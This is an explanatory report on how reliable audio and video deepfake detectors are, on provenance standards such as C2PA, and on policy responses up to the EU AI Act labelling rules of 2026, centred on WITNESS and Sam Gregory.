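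Even a tool that is 90 percent accurate can give many false warnings. Suppose it is right about 90 percent of real clips and 90 percent of fakes, and a newsroom gives it 100 clips, 10 of which are fake. It will flag nine of the fakes and nine of the 90 real clips, so half of its warnings will be wrong.

Gregory told WIRED that companies developing detection tools had prioritized American-accented English and faces common in the West. He said the tools' confidence falls sharply on material from places such as Bangladesh or Senegal, but gave no figure. Developers also trained many early tools on high-quality media, while many people in Africa film on cheap phones. As a result, a tool might clear a fake or flag a real recording.

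In February 2024 anlen and a colleague, Raquel Vázquez Llorente, tested free and cheap online detectors for the Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*. One tool rated a downloaded copy of the fake Biden robocall 74 percent likely to be fake. When they played the call, recorded it, and tested the recording, the result was "highly likely" to be real. In *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, Tuquero (2024) tried four tools on the same call, and only one flagged it.

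Tests on a single famous clip can't establish an error rate, but the weakness that anlen and Vázquez Llorente found matters in practice. In 2025 someone sent the Response Force an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which Bolivia's former president Evo Morales planned to disrupt elections. The file was a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device.

### Whether the gap persists

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages. It scored each tool on how well it ranked fakes above real clips, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Open-source audio detectors scored on average 48 percent lower than on the older tests their developers had used. The best commercial audio detector was right 89 percent of the time, which is close to Gregory's estimate.

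That 89 percent may be too high. When the researchers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. So the commercial tools helped determine some of the labels used to score them, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. But the test was also harder than everyday use, because users mostly submitted clips that were hard to judge.

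Newer studies often report the equal error rate. A detector calls a clip fake when its score passes a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off catches more fakes but also flags more real clips. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the detector mislabels the same share of real clips as of fakes. Guessing gives 50 percent. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on a commercial detector, summarises two tests that bear on Gregory's claim about language. In one, eleven academic detectors had error rates of 40 to 50 percent on social media clips in 14 languages, little better than guessing. In the other, on Indian languages, error rates ranged from 8 percent to 93 percent, at which a detector mislabels nearly every clip.

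The best research results are much more encouraging than the Response Force's casework. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on more than 100,000 clips in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, many of them degraded with compression, noise and echoes. The winning team's error rate was 5.1 percent, while an open-source detector trained on data from 2019 had an error rate of 42.6 percent on the same clips. The winning result shows that a detector can work well despite compression and noise.

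But most of the real speech in the test came from a single main speaker in fairly professional conditions, while a leaked call is often two people interrupting each other in a noisy room. None of the clips were in Khmer or Arabic. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that newer, AI-based compression methods reduce detectors' accuracy much more than MP3 does and lead some of them to mistake real speech for fake. If phone apps adopt these methods widely, detectors could start to flag real calls as fake.

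The gap persists, but it now depends less on what the best systems can do than on who can use them. WITNESS calls this the detection equity gap, meaning that the people who most need working tools and the skills to interpret their results don't have them. Wojciak and anlen welcome newer models that aim to work equally well in any language, but in 2025 the Response Force's experts still had trouble with Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic. Experts who didn't know the language had to rely on the software and couldn't spot its mistakes.

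Other journalists and researchers have fewer options than the Response Force. Paid tools can be good, but many Ghanaian newsrooms can't afford them. Richard Ngamita, who runs a group in Ghana that tracks digital threats, told WIRED that his team sends suspicious clips to a university in Europe. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute, a think tank, said that a confident answer takes at least a few weeks, which is too long when a tape appears the night before a vote.

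## What Gregory asked of platforms, AI companies and electoral authorities

Gregory thinks voters shouldn't have to work out by eye or ear whether a clip is fake. He told his TED audience that any tip they knew was already outdated. Deepfakes didn't use to blink, for example, and now they do. In his House testimony, he cited research showing that people are bad at recognising swapped faces and cloned speech. He wanted better detection for those who check media for the public, records of how people make media, and legal duties for the companies involved.

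Gregory (2023) also made an unusually bold forecast in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. He wrote that elections in the coming year were "poised to be deeply influenced" by malicious or deceptive AI. He was more cautious over the next four months, and his verdict in December 2024 contradicts the forecast, but his proposals don't depend on the forecast being right.

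### Detection for the people who check media

Gregory wants the best detection tools to go, with training, to journalists, human rights defenders, community leaders and election officials, but not to everyone. If anyone can use the tools, he said in his TED talk, they become "useless to everybody". Someone designing a new kind of fake can run each attempt through a public detector and keep adjusting it until it passes. He told the Carnegie Council that getting the tools and training to these groups was in some ways one of the easiest problems to solve, because it mostly takes money.

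The point about evasion is sound, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a journalist. Gregory distrusts laws that make people prove they are journalists, and a list of approved users would need similar proof. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force partly avoids this problem, because its experts run the tools themselves and share only their findings. But they are volunteers, and Gregory told WIRED that the service already struggled to work as fast as journalists needed. He also said it received a "huge number" of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the small total that WITNESS's percentages suggest, unless the experts analysed only some of them.

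Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute thinks too much money goes to detection, and told WIRED that it may draw funding away from news outlets and civil society groups that can build public trust. She also worried that tools that wrongly flag material from outside the US and Europe would make AI fakes seem more common than they are, and that legislators would then crack down on an imaginary problem.

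Part of the answer is that Gregory wants to fund many of the same people. A fact-checker who learns audio forensics is still a fact-checker after the election. And even a newsroom that everyone trusts can't tell its readers whether a leaked call is real unless somebody can check it. But Diya's objection still applies to money for research and commercial tools. Gregory conceded that not everyone trusts the journalists and fact-checkers he wants to equip. Where few people trust them, an accurate verdict may change little, and it could make sense to fund trustworthy newsrooms first.

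Anyone who does pay for detection needs to know which tools are worth having. In 2025 WITNESS published a standard for judging them, the Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection (TRIED) benchmark. anlen and Wojciak based it on Response Force cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts. Many AI benchmarks are tests that produce a score, but this one is a checklist. It covers whether a tool:

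- works on the noisy, compressed files that people actually share
- explains its results clearly
- suits the budget and skills of its intended users
- works equally well for different faces and languages
- gets regular updates
- fits in with other ways of checking a clip

Some of the problems behind the checklist are mundane. One fact-checker complained that a voice recognition tool required users to program in Python. Others couldn't interpret the confidence scores that many tools give. Journalists in Mexico ran an original photo and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results. One tool labelled the original as manipulated. anlen and Wojciak also want developers to take a detector offline when they stop maintaining it, since an outdated tool will keep producing answers.

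anlen and Wojciak accept that developers shouldn't publish everything. Exact details of a tool's training data would help people evade it, so they recommend general descriptions instead. That's sensible, but outsiders then can't check some of the answers, which often come from developers with a product to sell. anlen and Wojciak ask standards bodies to set minimum requirements and governments to subsidise access for journalists and human rights groups. Without such requirements, the benchmark is mostly useful as a list of questions for buyers to ask.

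### Provenance: how, not who

Provenance begins when someone makes or edits a clip, usually before detection, which tends to start once the clip is circulating. Gregory complained to the Senate that people used "watermarking" for quite different methods. He told the Carnegie Council that some also used it to mean fingerprinting, a method familiar from efforts to deal with terrorist content.

| Method | How it works | A weakness |
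|---|---|---|
| Visible label | A note such as "Made with AI" appears on the image or video | People can crop it out or remove it |
| Invisible watermark | The AI tool hides a signal in the media that software can find | One company's software may not recognise another's watermark |
| Signed metadata | Software attaches a record of how people made and edited the file | The record can get lost when people share the file |
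| Fingerprint | Software calculates a code from a file and looks for matches | It only finds copies of files that someone has already logged |

Gregory supports a standard for signed metadata from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of companies, civil society organisations and academics. When someone generates an image, edits it, puts it into a video and adds a voiceover, the software can add a cryptographically signed entry to the file's record at each stage. If someone later changes an entry, the signature no longer matches, which exposes the tampering. The standard also provides ways to reconnect a file with a record that has gone missing.

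Gregory calls this record a recipe. He prefers it to a label that only distinguishes AI from non-AI, because he expects most media to involve some AI and assumes that 99 percent of AI use is harmless. Such a label would do little to help people tell a comic voice filter from a forged confession.

He insists that the record should show how someone made a piece of media, not who they are. A person filming in a repressive country, or a satirist mocking a president, shouldn't have to give up their anonymity to use a camera or a chatbot. He particularly feared misuse under "fake news" laws, which often make people who share news identify themselves or prove that they are journalists. A government might pass such a law and later use provenance technology to enforce it. WITNESS belongs to the C2PA and co-chaired its taskforce on threats and harms, so Gregory was recommending a standard his own organisation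 had helped to shape.

Gregory wanted provenance records to be optional for anything people make without AI. But if these records become common, viewers may start to distrust files that lack them. He gave the example of a citizen journalist who leaves the record off for safety, while a foreign state's television channel documents everything it broadcasts but could still be lying.

"How, not who" is persuasive for someone filming soldiers, but less so for political advertising, where voters have good reason to ask who paid. Gregory himself said that it is hard to judge intent from content, and that people who investigate influence campaigns look at who is behind them.

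Provenance is also least useful for the recordings that worried Gregory most. Someone who leaks a phone call may well want no record of how they made the recording. People who heard the fake Biden robocall never saw a file, so metadata couldn't have helped them. A watermark in the sound might survive a phone line, but only if the cloning tool had added one, and people who run open-source models can delete the line of code that adds it. This gap is large because so many people use open-source models. Gregory told the House that people had made more than 11 billion images with models from just three open-source repositories.

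### The pipeline of responsibility

A platform can't show viewers a record of how a file was made if the AI tool never created one. Gregory therefore wants a "pipeline of responsibility", with duties for the companies that train AI models, the developers who build apps on them and the platforms where people share the results. He said even Meta probably couldn't identify synthetic media on its own platforms without help from the makers of the models. In his TED talk he asked governments to ensure "transparency, accountability, and liability" along the whole chain.

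Liability is the hardest of these to work out. A magician made the robocall's audio, a consultant paid for it and phone companies carried it. It's easy to agree that several of them share responsibility, but much harder to say what the maker of the voice tool should owe a voter. If the law doesn't settle this, each company can blame the others.

Gregory has long sided with open-source projects, but he acknowledged that it is much harder to build safeguards into open-source models. He also warned the Senate that small developers might not be able to build reliable watermarks, and that excluding these developers could entrench a handful of large companies.

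He was harsher about the large companies. He told the Carnegie Council that while they were cutting their safety teams, they seemed to be hiring many people to work on public policy, though he gave no figures. This made him worry about regulatory capture, where companies shape rules to suit themselves. But he didn't think a proposal was bad just because companies liked it. Many of them were pushing provenance, and he supported it as long as its designers protected privacy and made it work for people everywhere.

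### Rules for campaigns, and the risk to satire

Gregory directed few of his requests to electoral authorities. In his testimony and interviews, he mentioned election officials mainly as people who need detection tools, and he aimed his proposals for rules at legislators. In the most relevant proposal, he told the Carnegie Council that a law could require campaigns to put a visible label, a watermark and provenance metadata on their official material, and that this was "kind of easy" because the category is so narrow. He had also told the Senate that visible labels could be useful in election advertising, as a bill called the REAL Political Ads Act proposed.

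It is easy partly because it leaves out the hardest cases. An authority can identify an official campaign and fine it, but the people behind the fake Šimečka recording or the Biden robocall would never have labelled their work. Labels also have limits when campaigns do use them. A label on the Suharto video would have addressed disclosure but not consent, and WITNESS was still concerned about Fidesz's video of a grieving girl even though a caption said it might be AI.

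Broad bans on deceptive content carry the same risk to satire and dissent that Gregory saw in China's rules. In November 2025 WITNESS objected that draft rules in India could lead to over-broad takedowns of satire, art and journalism, according to a summary in WITNESS's *News and Events*. Gregory commented that "we cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries", meaning that companies earlier in the pipeline should also have duties.

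Meta's Oversight Board also came to prefer labels to removal. In February 2024 it ruled on a video edited to make Joe Biden appear to touch his adult granddaughter's chest inappropriately. Meta's policy allowed the video, partly because it was made without AI. The policy also covered only words people had never said, not things they had never done. In *We Need to Act on Online Disinformation Now*, Thorning-Schmidt (2024) explained that the board wanted Meta to close both gaps and to label altered media instead of deleting it, unless the post broke another rule. A label is much better than deletion for a satirist, but it is a weaker remedy for a candidate whose cloned voice starts circulating the night before a vote.

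WITNESS asked the board for further measures in December 2025, in a case about an AI-generated video that falsely showed destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. Its recommendations to Meta included investing in provenance and detection, strengthening fact-checking and protecting people's likenesses.

### Advice to voters and reporters

For voters deciding what to believe in the meantime, Gregory recommended SIFT, a routine for checking where a clip came from. He told PBS that using it on some deepfakes would lead back to a satirical site.

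The routine is less useful for a leaked call, because there may be no original online and a lack of other coverage may only mean that newsrooms are still checking. The best advice then is probably just the first step, to stop and not share the recording yet.

Gregory criticised journalists for publishing articles such as "five tips" for spotting AI. He told fact-checkers that they would increasingly have to show that something was real, whereas much of their work had been showing that things were false. He also wanted people who document abuses to film, archive and present their footage in ways that would help them rebut later claims that it was AI. Claire Wardle warned newsrooms that many people who spread disinformation have small audiences and are desperate for the media to give them a bigger one.

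### What governments and companies had adopted by December 2026

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required clear labels on deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). AI companies must also add machine-readable marks to their systems' output. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July (European Commission, 2026), and CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among them.

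Companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. They now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). On 2 December, the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The first of Gregory's recommendations to the House was a law on such images, and in July 2025 he called for "clear red lines" against them, according to Digital Watch.

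WITNESS helped draft the code and calls it real progress, but WITNESS (2026) objects that the most important part is optional. Companies must flag that AI made something, but they are only encouraged to keep the fuller record of where a file came from and what people changed, which Gregory calls the recipe. They are also only encouraged to mark the output of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This second gap is probably more serious for elections, because someone planning a malicious voice clone can choose a model that adds no mark. WITNESS also wants independent oversight and public reporting, and it doesn't want exemptions for satire and edited journalism to become loopholes.

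The "how, not who" problem came up during the drafting as a dispute over privacy. WITNESS complained that the second draft's main rule on signed metadata had no explicit privacy protection, even though people disagree about what counts as personal data in that metadata.

WITNESS also welcomed the code's requirement that signatories offer free tools for detecting AI-made content. This is harder to reconcile with Gregory's earlier argument. Tools that look for a mark the company added itself should be more reliable than software that relies on traces left by AI generation. But someone trying to remove the mark could use the same tool to check whether they had succeeded, which is the kind of evasion he warned about in 2023.

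Companies are also working together more. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, writes that Google is helping to spread the C2PA standard and has partnered with Apple, OpenAI and the voice company ElevenLabs, among others, to promote trust across platforms. If their tools can recognise each other's marks, one of the weaknesses Gregory described to Congress will shrink. Some of the marks that companies add for Europe may then appear in American campaign ads, but Article 50 doesn't oblige a campaign in Texas to show its voters a label.
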